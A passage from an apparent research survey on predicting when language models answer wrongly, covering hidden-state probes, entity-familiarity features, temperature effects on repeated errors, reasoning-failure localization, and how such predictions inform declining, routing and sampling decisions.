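| Qwen | Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Llama | Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 |
| Qwen | Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 |
| Llama | Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 |

The predictors' accuracies are nearly equal, but Qwen gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right and Llama 78.3%, so always predicting "right" would do just as well. AUROC is more informative. By that measure, Qwen was three points better than Llama at predicting Qwen's success, as would be expected from a private signal, but Llama had no such advantage in predicting its own. Xiao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from self-prediction in tests on other models either.

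They also trained one 8-billion-parameter model on the past results of eight models. Given only the question, it was about 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on one model's results. Results from other models therefore help to predict which questions a given model will get wrong, as expected if many of the same questions are hard for different models.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with probes in *Masked by Consensus*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two of maths problems. For each model, they trained one linear probe on its own hidden states at the end of the question and others on the hidden states of different models reading the same question. All the probes for a given model learned to predict whether that model's greedy answers were correct.

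On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states did not generally predict its success better than other models' hidden states did. Gemma's probe beat the others at predicting Gemma's success on factual questions, but Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best for predicting the other two models' success. This suggests that Gemma represents questions better in general.

### Questions that only one model gets right

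Equal scores on a full test set don't prove that models lack private information, because they tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Ashuach and colleagues found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems.

Suppose models A and B each get half the questions right, and are either both right or both wrong on 80% of them. A probe that predicted B's success perfectly from B's hidden states, using no information about A, would predict A's success with an AUROC of 0.80. A probe with imperfect private information about A could easily do worse. So when two models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, private information about one can be used to predict the other's success.

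To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. A simple model from educational testing shows why this helps. Let A's odds of answering a question correctly be a/d and B's be b/d, where a and b are the models' abilities and d is the question's difficulty. If the outcomes are otherwise independent, then among questions that only one model gets right, the odds that it was A are

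(a/d) / (b/d) = a/b.

The difficulty cancels out, so a score that measured only shared difficulty would have an AUROC of 0.5 on these questions.

On factual questions, each model's own probe beat the probes on other models' hidden states in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was about 5%, but this isn't five points of AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score,

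(own − other) / (1 − other).

In a later version of the test that also included a 32-billion-parameter model, the three smaller models' lead in AUROC averaged 0.015 to 0.034 across layers and was 0.03 to 0.08 at the best layers. The lead was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones, which fits the idea that it depends on whether the model has retrieved the fact.

On trivia, the models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layers, inferred from the reported figures. So even a probe using its own model's hidden states can barely predict which of these questions the model will get right.

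For maths, probes on a model's own hidden states had no such advantage. On one set of word problems, probes on another model's hidden states did better, by 0.09 to 0.145 at the best layers, although each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. Ashuach and colleagues conclude that mathematical difficulty depends on the structure of the problem, which any model can detect. Another possibility is that when two similar models disagree about a maths problem, one of them has made a slip during a long calculation, which the hidden states of the question might not predict.

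### Does selecting the disagreements create the effect?

Testing on questions that exactly one model answers correctly may exaggerate the advantage of a model's own hidden states. Suppose Llama's hidden states reflect only how hard a question is for both models, while Gemma's also show whether Gemma knows the fact. A probe trained on Gemma's hidden states to predict Llama's success will use both signals, because the two models usually succeed together. But when only one model is right, signs that Gemma knows the fact predict that Llama will fail. The probe on Gemma then scores below 0.5, while Llama's own probe scores 0.5 and looks better, even though Llama's hidden states contain no information specific to Llama.

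The measured lead therefore combines the private signals of both models. Ashuach and colleagues avoid making this worse by training the probes on all questions, not just the disagreements. They also consider the objection that questions near the limit of a model's ability are unusual. They reply that this should hurt all probes equally, whereas performance fell more for the probes on other models. The problem described here affects only the probes on other models, so their reply doesn't answer it.

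The results still support some private signal about a model's own success. If neither model in a pair had one, the selection would have nothing to reverse and the lead should be zero. Since the lead appeared for every pair on factual questions, at least two of the three models must have such a signal. Its size is less certain. A detector in use also can't be limited to these questions, because finding them requires the correct answers.

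### Features for known and unknown names

Another way to look for ignorance is to find a signal inside the model and change it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a few active features out of many thousands. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

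Some features were active almost exclusively on known names, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and others on unknown names, such as the invented "Turquoise Submarine". The same features distinguished known from unknown names for all four kinds of name. As expected, on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the features for unknown names were active more often and the features for known names less often.

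When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. They used random features as a comparison. These experiments show that the model uses the signal when deciding whether to answer, which a correlation between a probe and errors could not establish.

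But names that one model can't identify are usually hard for other models to identify too, so the signal could still match predictions made from a list of famous names. A stronger test would use names that one model can identify and another, equally capable model can't. The songs partly provide this test, since a model trained later might be able to identify them.

Familiar names may account for much of what probes detect. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses X, Y and Z", and trained probes on the model's hidden states for that sentence. On the three factual question sets, these probes kept 54%, 75% and 74% of the original probes' advantage over guessing. On the school maths word problems, they did no better than chance, presumably because you can't tell how hard a calculation is from words like "savings account".

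A model can know a name without knowing a particular fact about it. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) found directions in the hidden states that separate facts a model is about to recall correctly from facts it is about to get wrong. Ferrando and colleagues found a related feature in a small Gemma chat model. Among questions the model didn't refuse, the feature predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

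### When the model recalls the wrong fact

A signal for missing knowledge won't catch errors that come from knowledge the model has. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name next to Chicago may correctly say that he worked there, but it may also say he was born there. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared such errors with guesses about unfamiliar people.

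Researchers gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 incomplete sentences, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the predicted next word changed. If the change was larger than the average for right answers, they counted the error as associated with the subject, and otherwise as unassociated. For Llama, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were not.

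The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from right answers. The researchers trained a separate probe for each kind.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
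| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, and much less whether what it recalls is true. This result is partly due to their sorting method, which uses the model's internal workings to identify errors that look like recall. But page views, which are measured outside the model, show the same pattern.

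Page views also show how much of the ignorance signal can be obtained from public data. For Llama's unassociated errors, they had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best probe. That gap is larger than it looks, because moving from 0.87 to 0.93 would take an additional independent signal with an AUROC of about 0.83 by itself. Some of that extra signal may come from the kind of fact requested, since the name of someone's father is harder to recall than the country a city is in.

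Associated errors are more common for famous subjects. For the most-visited third of subjects, 14% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so about three in ten errors were associated. For the least-visited subjects, only 1% of answers were associated errors. Detectors that look for ignorance will therefore miss a larger share of errors on the subjects people ask about most.

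Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to refuse when it would otherwise make an unassociated error. On new questions, it refused 82% of the time when it would have made an unassociated error, 28% when it would have made an associated error, and 29.5% when it would have been right.

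## Which errors recur on resampling, and what temperature changes

A model can repeat an error every time at one temperature and make it only half the time at another. Some errors recur on nearly every resample but disappear when someone rewords the prompt. Repeated failure is therefore an imperfect sign that a model lacks a fact, though researchers often treat it as one because a model that lacks a fact should usually get the question wrong again.

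### Temperature and a one-token answer

Before sampling, the model computes a score l_i, called a logit, for every token i. The sampling routine divides the logits by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities:

p_i(T) = exp(l_i/T) / Σ_m exp(l_m/T).

Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. As T approaches 0, the most probable token's probability approaches 1, and as T grows, all tokens approach equal probability.

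Suppose an answer is a single token. On question A, the right answer has a probability of 0.4 at T = 1, and two wrong answers have 0.5 and 0.1. Setting T = 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the right answer's probability falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.38. It is about 0.29 at T = 0.25 and approaches 0 as T does. Question B has the same three probabilities, but its right answer has the 0.5.

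| Temperature | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Average variance within questions | Pooled AUROC of a difficulty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.238 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.206 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.088 | 0.90 |
| Near 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is for a detector that scores every answer to B above every answer to A. It uses no information about the particular answer, yet it goes from nearly useless to perfect as the temperature falls. When the temperature is near zero, the accuracy on each question is 0 or 1, as under greedy decoding, so predicting which questions the model will get wrong is the same as predicting which answers are wrong.

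The sampling routine applies the temperature after the model has computed its hidden states, so a pre-generation probe gives question A the same score at every temperature. A probe trained on error rates at temperature 1, as Miftakhova and Zaytsev's probes were, would ideally predict A's 60% error rate at that temperature, but a system using greedy decoding would always get A wrong.

Detectors that use token probabilities can have the same problem. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that common software, including OpenAI's interface, typically reports the probabilities for T = 1 whatever temperature the user has set. At T = 0.1, the model would give the main wrong answer to A 90% of the time, but the reported probability would still be 0.5.

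### Why longer answers are less simple

Temperature changes the probability of each token separately, so it doesn't simply favour the most probable complete answers. If p(x) is the probability of a whole answer x at T = 1, its probability at temperature T is

p(x)^(1/T) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_n),

where Z_t is the total used for rescaling at step t. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this formula to show that different answers are generally rescaled by different amounts, because each Z_t depends on the tokens before it.

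Suppose an answer can open in two ways. The first opening has a probability of 0.6 and leads to six different wrong answers, each with an overall probability of 0.1. The second has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to the right answer, which is four times as probable as any wrong answer. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling would raise the right answer's probability to 0.16/0.22, or 0.73. Sampling at T = 0.5 instead lowers it to 0.16/0.52, or 0.31, and greedy decoding always picks the first opening and gets the question wrong.

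*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a general tendency for low temperatures to favour tokens that lead to many improbable completions over tokens that lead to a few probable ones. So knowing the probability of every complete answer isn't enough to tell whether a lower temperature would help.

### Accuracy at different temperatures

In the one-token case, accuracy on question A is 0 at T = 0, peaks at about 0.40 just below T = 1, and then declines. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) found in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* that nearly all real questions follow either this single-peaked pattern or a simpler one, in which accuracy starts at 1 and falls steadily as temperature rises. They tested four models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on code, maths and multiple-choice questions, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

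Many of the questions with zero accuracy at T = 0 reach their highest accuracy at a temperature very close to 0. These are mostly easy questions, which the model often gets right once sampling adds a little randomness. A study that labels questions by greedy answers would count them as complete failures.

Such changes can cancel out in an average. The average accuracy on questions A and B is 45% at T = 1 and 50% at T = 0, although accuracy rises by 50 points on one question and falls by 40 on the other. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared T = 0 with T = 1 for four recent open-weight models on 1,094 factual questions. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point for every model, but each model may have got different questions right at the two temperatures.

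*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) also found that temperature mostly had small effects on accuracy. T = 0 gave the highest accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. With documents of 32,000 tokens, the median difference between the best and worst temperatures was about two points, though the difference reached seven to nine points for some models.

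Above T = 1, some models lose accuracy because they more often fail to reach an answer. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, ran 13 open-weight models at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. On 50 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, six models lost 17 to 38 points of accuracy between 0.7 and 1.3, while the other seven lost at most 10. In those six, the share of outputs that hit the length limit or never reached an answer rose by 26 to 78 points, and wrong stated answers did not become more common.

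Training after the initial stage affects how badly this happens. Llama 3.1 8B lost 38 points, while Hermes 3, which other developers trained from the same base model, lost 19. La Rosa also had another language model inspect a sample of the outputs. In that sample, every Llama output that hit the limit at temperature 1.3 had become incoherent, while those that hit it at 0.7 were coherent but unfinished.

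### Detectors at different temperatures

Temperature directly affects detectors that compare several answers. At very low temperatures, nearly all the answers agree, so their agreement reveals little. At very high temperatures, the answers also differ for reasons unrelated to whether the model is wrong. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) found that such detectors generally worked best on Mistral 7B at temperatures of about 0.5 to 1.

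Changing the temperature within the usual range makes little difference to AUROC. *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) tested Llama 3.2 3B on trivia at temperatures of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.816, 0.826 and 0.821, respectively. SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against other samples, improved from 0.842 to 0.874 over the same range. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) tried temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that more varied answers did not consistently raise AUROC.

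*Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) found a clearer trend for white-box detectors. It trained probes on attention maps, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes the text. On trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B, all the trained probes improved as the temperature rose. The study used 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong answers at each temperature, so a change in the error rate can't explain the improvement.

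In the one-token example, by contrast, the difficulty score gets worse as the temperature rises. The probes may do better because higher temperatures add a new kind of error that is easier to spot, such as the incoherent text that La Rosa observed. The attention-map study also suggests that errors are different in kind at higher temperatures, but it did not test this. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question at each temperature, with incoherent outputs removed, would show whether the probes get better at recognising false answers.

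### Errors that the model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that recur on every resample. They took a model's greedy answer to a question and drew 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. If the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They called any other wrong greedy answer an inconsistent error.

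Under this definition, lowering the temperature can change an error from inconsistent to self-consistent without any change in the model. The main wrong answer to question A would appear in all 15 samples less than 0.05% of the time at T = 0.5, 22% of the time at T = 0.1, and 84% of the time at T = 0.05.

A model can also be less certain of an error than passing the test at T = 0.5 suggests. If there is only one rival answer, a wrong answer with a probability of 0.82 at T = 1 has about an even chance of appearing in all 15 samples at T = 0.5. At T = 1, the model would give the rival answer, which might be right, almost one time in five.

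Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors for Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion. On trivia and science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the errors as models grew.

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tested each kind of error separately, using the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right answers each time. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four models and two sets of questions.

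| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy fails, as expected, on self-consistent errors, which the model repeats across samples. It even falls below 0.5, because samples disagreed for some of the right answers. The other detectors' results are more informative because agreement between samples doesn't directly determine their scores. They all did worse on self-consistent errors, but the probes remained well above chance. However, the probes were trained specifically on self-consistent errors, so a probe trained on an ordinary mixture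 might do worse.

Because each question has only one greedy answer, these scores don't show whether the probes rely on the question or the answer. Predicting which questions the model will get wrong is also almost the same task here as predicting which answers are wrong, because a self-consistent error is by design an answer to a question that the model nearly always gets wrong at T = 0.5.

The proposed remedy uses a second model as a verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and a separate probe on its hidden states scores the answer. The final score is

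(1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the verifier),

where Tan and colleagues chose λ on validation data. On self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC by six points for probes tested on the question set used in training, and by eight points for probes tested on the other set.

They tried this because models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, consistently made only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors.

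Part of the improvement seems to come from using a model that knows more. For science answers written by Qwen2.5 7B, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on self-consistent errors. Probes on two verifiers with 3 billion parameters scored about 0.81 alone, while probes on Llama 70B and Qwen 72B scored 0.87. The best weight on the verifier's probe (λ) was 0.85 for Llama 70B and 1 for Qwen 72B, so Qwen 7B's hidden states contributed little or nothing. Combining Qwen 7B's probe with those of the two small verifiers still raised the AUROC, to 0.84 and 0.85, which is better evidence that a second model can add information the first one lacks.

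### Errors on questions the model can answer

A repeated error may also depend on the prompt. The study by Simhi and colleagues that sorted facts by a model's six answers to each found that changing the surrounding text made models err on questions they had always got right. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorted questions the same way. On trivia, three models got 65–67% of the questions right all six times and 29–32% wrong all six times, leaving only 3–4% with a mixture of right and wrong answers. On Natural Questions, which uses questions people typed into Google, about 5% were mixed.

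Five of the six answers were sampled at temperature 0.5, and each answer was limited to five tokens. Under these conditions, the question largely determines whether an answer is right, so a detector of individual errors can add little. The true share of questions with varying answers must be higher than the measured share, since five samples will miss many rare outcomes.

In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues also prompted models with ordinary requests for help, which led them to make errors on 4–11% of the questions they had seemed to know. Two models that knew the same facts rarely made errors on the same ones. On a scale from 0 (no shared errors) to 1 (identical errors), their overlap was 0.09 to 0.16, compared with 0.29 to 0.47 for a single model under two kinds of prompt.

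Simhi and colleagues checked the sorting by steering the models, which means adding a fixed vector to some of a model's internal values as it answers. The vector pointed from the average of those values for wrong answers towards their average for right ones. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should help only when the model already knows the answer. On trivia, it corrected 13–21% of errors on questions the models had seemed to know and 5–7% of those on questions they had seemed not to know. The difference supports the sorting, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

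Hidden states contain some information about which kind of error a model has made. In the 2024 study, a linear classifier sorted answers into three groups: right, wrong although the model knew the answer, and wrong because it didn't. Its accuracy on trivia was about 50% for most prompts and 60–70% when the prompt included false answers as examples, compared with 33% for guessing.

### Wrong answers given with high certainty

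Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for high-certainty errors on questions that models had answered correctly under another prompt. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. In the larger set of tests in *HACK*, between 9% and 43% of the errors models made despite knowing the answer were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, measure and questions.

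"High certainty" can mean a fairly low threshold. In one test of Mistral 7B, it meant a first-token probability above 0.5, and about 20% of the errors met that threshold. These answers could still change often on resampling at T = 1. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral is a stronger case, because about 20% of its errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

Errors with a high first-token probability tended to recur under different prompts, which suggests they aren't random noise. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, the sets of these errors under two prompts had an overlap of 0.27, compared with 0.04 for randomly chosen errors.

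A model that repeatedly gets a question wrong may still know the answer. It may give the same wrong answer almost every time under one prompt and the right answer six times out of six under another. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls such errors semantic illusions, after an effect in people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's.

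In *HACK*, methods that withhold uncertain answers did well on errors overall but caught far fewer of the high-certainty ones. Linear probes on hidden states were more consistent. Simhi and colleagues improved the probe's results on high-certainty errors by making them 65% of its training data, but it still missed many.

### Where a chain of reasoning fails

A long solution can go wrong at the start, partway through or at the very end. To find out which, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, resampled from many points within each wrong solution. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 36,000 hard maths problems:

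1. Sample solutions at T = 0.7, usually four per problem, and keep those with wrong final answers.
2. Divide the reasoning into steps of at least 400 tokens.
3. Have the model finish the solution eight times from the bare problem, from the first and second steps, and from every second step after that. Use 16 continuations at some of these points for a more precise estimate.
4. At each point, record the share of continuations that reach the right answer. This estimates the chance of success given the text so far, which earlier calculations called r_t.
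5. For each point, take the highest share recorded there or at any later point in the solution. If this is 0.1 or less, count success as out of reach from then on.

The last step uses the highest later value because a point with no successes in eight continuations may be followed by one with several. The threshold of 0.1 allows one success in 16 continuations but no successes in eight.

Subhnil and colleagues sort wrong solutions by the point at which the model can no longer reach the right answer. In a capability gap, the model can't reach it even when starting from the problem alone. In a near miss, the model could still have reached it from every tested point. In the remaining cases, the model can reach it at first but no longer can after one particular step. For example, a model may choose a valid method, make a sign error and then build on the wrong result. Capability gaps made up more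 than half of the wrong solutions for both models.

A detector trained in the usual way missed some of these types much more often than others. Subhnil and colleagues trained a small network on hidden states from the successive steps to predict whether the final answer was right. Its overall AUROC was 0.81 for both models, while a classifier using text features scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The table shows how often the network rated a wrong solution at least 50% likely to be right.

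| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| One fatal step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

After the researchers controlled for the chance of success at the start, the solution's length, the position of the answer and the problem's difficulty, the gap between fatal steps and near misses was 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 points for the 4B model. The 4B model's gap was above zero but below the minimum they had set in advance for a meaningful effect.

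As with self-consistent errors, the detector was worse at catching errors that the model would probably repeat. After a fatal step, the model may reason towards its wrong answer much as it would towards a right one. The reasoning in a near miss may still contain signs of doubt or an alternative that leads to the right answer. The study did not test this explanation.

A second probe on the same hidden states reversed the pattern, so the states alone don't determine it. For wrong solutions, this probe was trained to predict the share of successful continuations at each point instead of the final result. Subhnil and colleagues measured how often each probe scored a fatal-step solution above a near miss. For the 8B model, the first probe did so 76% of the time and the second 40%. For the 4B model, the figures were 67% and 36%.

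This fits what the second probe learned, since near misses by definition have more successful continuations near the end. But the two probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not be the only cause.

Finding the fatal step was harder. On the 4B model, a probe trained for this task got within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that used only the length of the solution. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. This may be partly because the labels come from only a few continuations per point.

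### What repeated failure can't establish

How low must a model's accuracy be if it gets a question wrong k times in a row? With independent samples, the upper 95% confidence limit on its accuracy is

1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, the 95% upper confidence bound on the model's accuracy on that question is 45% for the five samples that Simhi and colleagues drew, 18% for 15 samples and 0.3% for 1,000. Few questions in *HACK* had mixed answers, so most of the questions that a model got wrong all six times probably did have very low accuracy under those settings. But six answers can't establish this for any one question.

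The continuations in the study by Subhnil and colleagues have the same limitation. If a continuation from some point has a one-in-five chance of succeeding, eight independent tries will all fail 17% of the time. Some labels differed in a second set based on half as many continuations. Of the 815 solutions that the second set marked as having a fatal step, the main set put 84 in another category, usually capability gap.

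Low accuracy is also specific to the settings used in the test. Suppose that at T = 1 a right answer has a probability of 0.1 and a single wrong answer has 0.9. At T = 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. Five samples would all miss it 59% of the time at T = 1 and 94% of the time at T = 0.5. Length limits can have a similar effect. In the study by Subhnil and colleagues, the original solutions could use 16,000 tokens, but each continuation stopped after 4,096, so some problems may count as capability gaps because the model ran out of tokens.

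Even a true accuracy of zero wouldn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can often help models recall facts they couldn't recall directly. Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 samples. On a maths problem, the model may know every fact and method it needs and still fail to combine them.

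A success doesn't prove knowledge either, since a model can produce the right answer by chance. Subhnil and colleagues counted a continuation as successful whenever its final answer was right, even if its argument was invalid.

The pattern of wrong answers offers some further evidence, but it too depends on temperature. A model that has learned nothing about which day of the week someone was born should spread its guesses over the week at T = 1. If it answers Tuesday nearly every time, it has probably learned something false or misleading. At a low temperature, the same behaviour is much weaker evidence of that. If the model gives Tuesday a probability of 0.2 and the other six days 0.133 each at T = 1, it will answer Tuesday 27% of the time at T = 0.5 and 91% of the time at T = 0.1.

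## Which oversight decisions each prediction can support

Before the model answers, a system can base its decisions only on a prediction about the question. Once an answer exists, the system can also use signals in the answer. Some decisions, such as choosing among ten answers to one question, depend entirely on those signals.

| Decision | What the system needs to predict |
|---|---|
| Decline to answer | The error rate on the question |
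| Retrieve documents | The error rate, and whether missing knowledge causes it |
| Send the question to a stronger model | Both models' error rates on the question |
| Set the number of samples | The error rate, and whether the wrong answers agree |
| Choose among several answers | Which answers to this question are wrong |
| Block one finished answer | Whether this answer is wrong |
| Send one action to a reviewer | Whether this action is wrong |

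A question-level score gives some help with the last two decisions, since answers to hard questions are more often wrong.

### A thousand questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions once each. It has a 95% chance of answering each of 800 easy questions correctly and a 20% chance on each of 200 hard ones. On average, it makes 40 errors on the easy questions and 160 on the hard ones.

Withholding every answer to a hard question removes 160 errors and 40 correct answers, and raises the accuracy of the remaining answers from 80% to 95%. A score that depends only on the question's error rate can't distinguish the other 40 errors from the correct answers to easy questions, because all 800 easy questions have the same error rate. Such a score still has a pooled AUROC of 0.875.

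If we add a detector that compares answers to the same question, it might catch 60% of wrong answers and falsely flag 10% of right ones. On the easy questions, it would then block 24 of the 40 errors and 76 correct answers. Accuracy on the remaining answers would rise to 97.7%, but about three quarters of the blocked answers would be right.

Whether withholding answers is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a right answer is worth 1, a withheld answer 0 and a wrong answer −c, then withholding answers to the hard group of questions is worthwhile when c is above 0.25, and withholding the flagged answers is worthwhile only when c is above about 3.2. Review is easier to justify, because a reviewer can release the correct answers. Checking the 100 flagged answers would find 24 errors, compared with about five in 100 random answers to easy questions.

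Many real detectors are weaker than this one. If scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, its detection and false alarm rates imply a within-question AUROC of about 0.86. The probes that Campos and colleagues placed at the end of a program scored 0.78 for GPT-OSS and 0.62 for Qwen. At the same 10% false alarm rate, detectors with those AUROCs would find about 17 and 8 of the 40 errors, respectively.

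### Declining, retrieving and routing

A model can be much more accurate on the questions it answers if it declines those that a question-only probe rates as risky. *HALT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper closely related to *DRIFT*, tested this with Qwen2.5 7B on trivia. Accuracy was 85.7% when the model answered everything, 91.6% when it declined the riskiest fifth of questions, and 97.7% when it declined the riskiest three fifths.

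The first refusals are the most useful. If a model declines the riskiest 20 of 100 questions, it avoids about 8 wrong answers and loses 12 right ones. If it declines another 40, it avoids only about 6 more wrong answers and loses 34 more right ones.

The probe doesn't need the answer, so it can run while the model starts writing. Bhatnagar and colleagues propose sending risky questions to a stronger model or a document search, which would delay the reply by less than the time needed to generate one token. In their January 2026 draft, the figure for how much this improves the answers is blank.

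A high predicted error rate is not enough reason to retrieve documents, because they help mainly when the model lacks a fact. A system could rerun the probe with the document in the prompt and check whether the predicted error rate falls, as it did when Kadavath and colleagues gave their model an article on the rodeo hall of fame.

Routing depends on how much better the stronger model would do. If both models have 20% accuracy on a question, sending it to the more expensive one wastes money. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore trained a separate probe for each model, or each reasoning setting of a model, and picked the option i with the highest value of

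p̂_i − λĉ_i.

Here p̂_i is the predicted chance of success, ĉ_i is the average cost scaled to between 0 and 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. The five options were two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort.

On the MATH benchmark, the router matched the best option's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025, a harder set of 30 competition problems, it matched the best option's 93.3% for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On school maths problems, it routed questions to a small Qwen model that scored 94.5% for $0.34, while GPT-OSS at high effort scored 94.4% for $2.40. This last saving doesn't require a probe, because the models' average scores already show that the cheaper one is good enough.

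Lugoloobi and colleagues tried a range of values for λ and reported the trade-offs. A user would have to choose λ in advance, so the savings could be smaller in practice. Where the probes were less accurate, the router also fell further short of a router with perfect information about each model's success.

### Setting the number of samples

Taking a majority vote over extra samples can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the question. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote over 31 samples is right about 87% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 13% of the time. If the model is right 99% of the time, one sample is nearly always enough.

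Zhou and colleagues tested whether different parts of an answer should guide different decisions. They used certainty early in the answer, which had predicted question difficulty, to decide how many answers to draw. They used certainty near the end, which had better separated right from wrong answers to one question, to weight the votes:

1. Sample answers and measure the average logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens of each.
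2. Stop when 32 answers have exceeded a threshold, or after 256 answers in total. The threshold for each model comes from separate data.
3. Rank all the valid answers by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens. The lowest gets one vote, the next two votes, and so on.
4. Return the answer with the most votes.

The table separates the effects of the two decisions, averaged over five models and three tests.

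| Number of samples | Votes | Accuracy | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 per question | Equal | 78.71% | 100% |
| 256 per question | Weighted by late certainty | 79.71% | 100% |
| Set by early certainty | Equal | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Set by early certainty | Weighted by late certainty | 79.54% | 17.6% |

Using certainty early in the answer reduces compute, and using certainty at the end improves accuracy. Weighting votes by certainty over the whole answer gave 79.13% accuracy with the same reduced compute, slightly less than weighting by certainty at the end alone.

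The results for individual models also fit this pattern. Compared with giving all 256 samples equal votes, the full method gained 0.9 to 2.1 points for the three models whose logit gap had a within-question AUROC of about 0.65 or more. It lost 0.02 points for GPT-OSS-20B (AUROC 0.53) and 0.53 points for Gemma 4 26B (AUROC 0.57).

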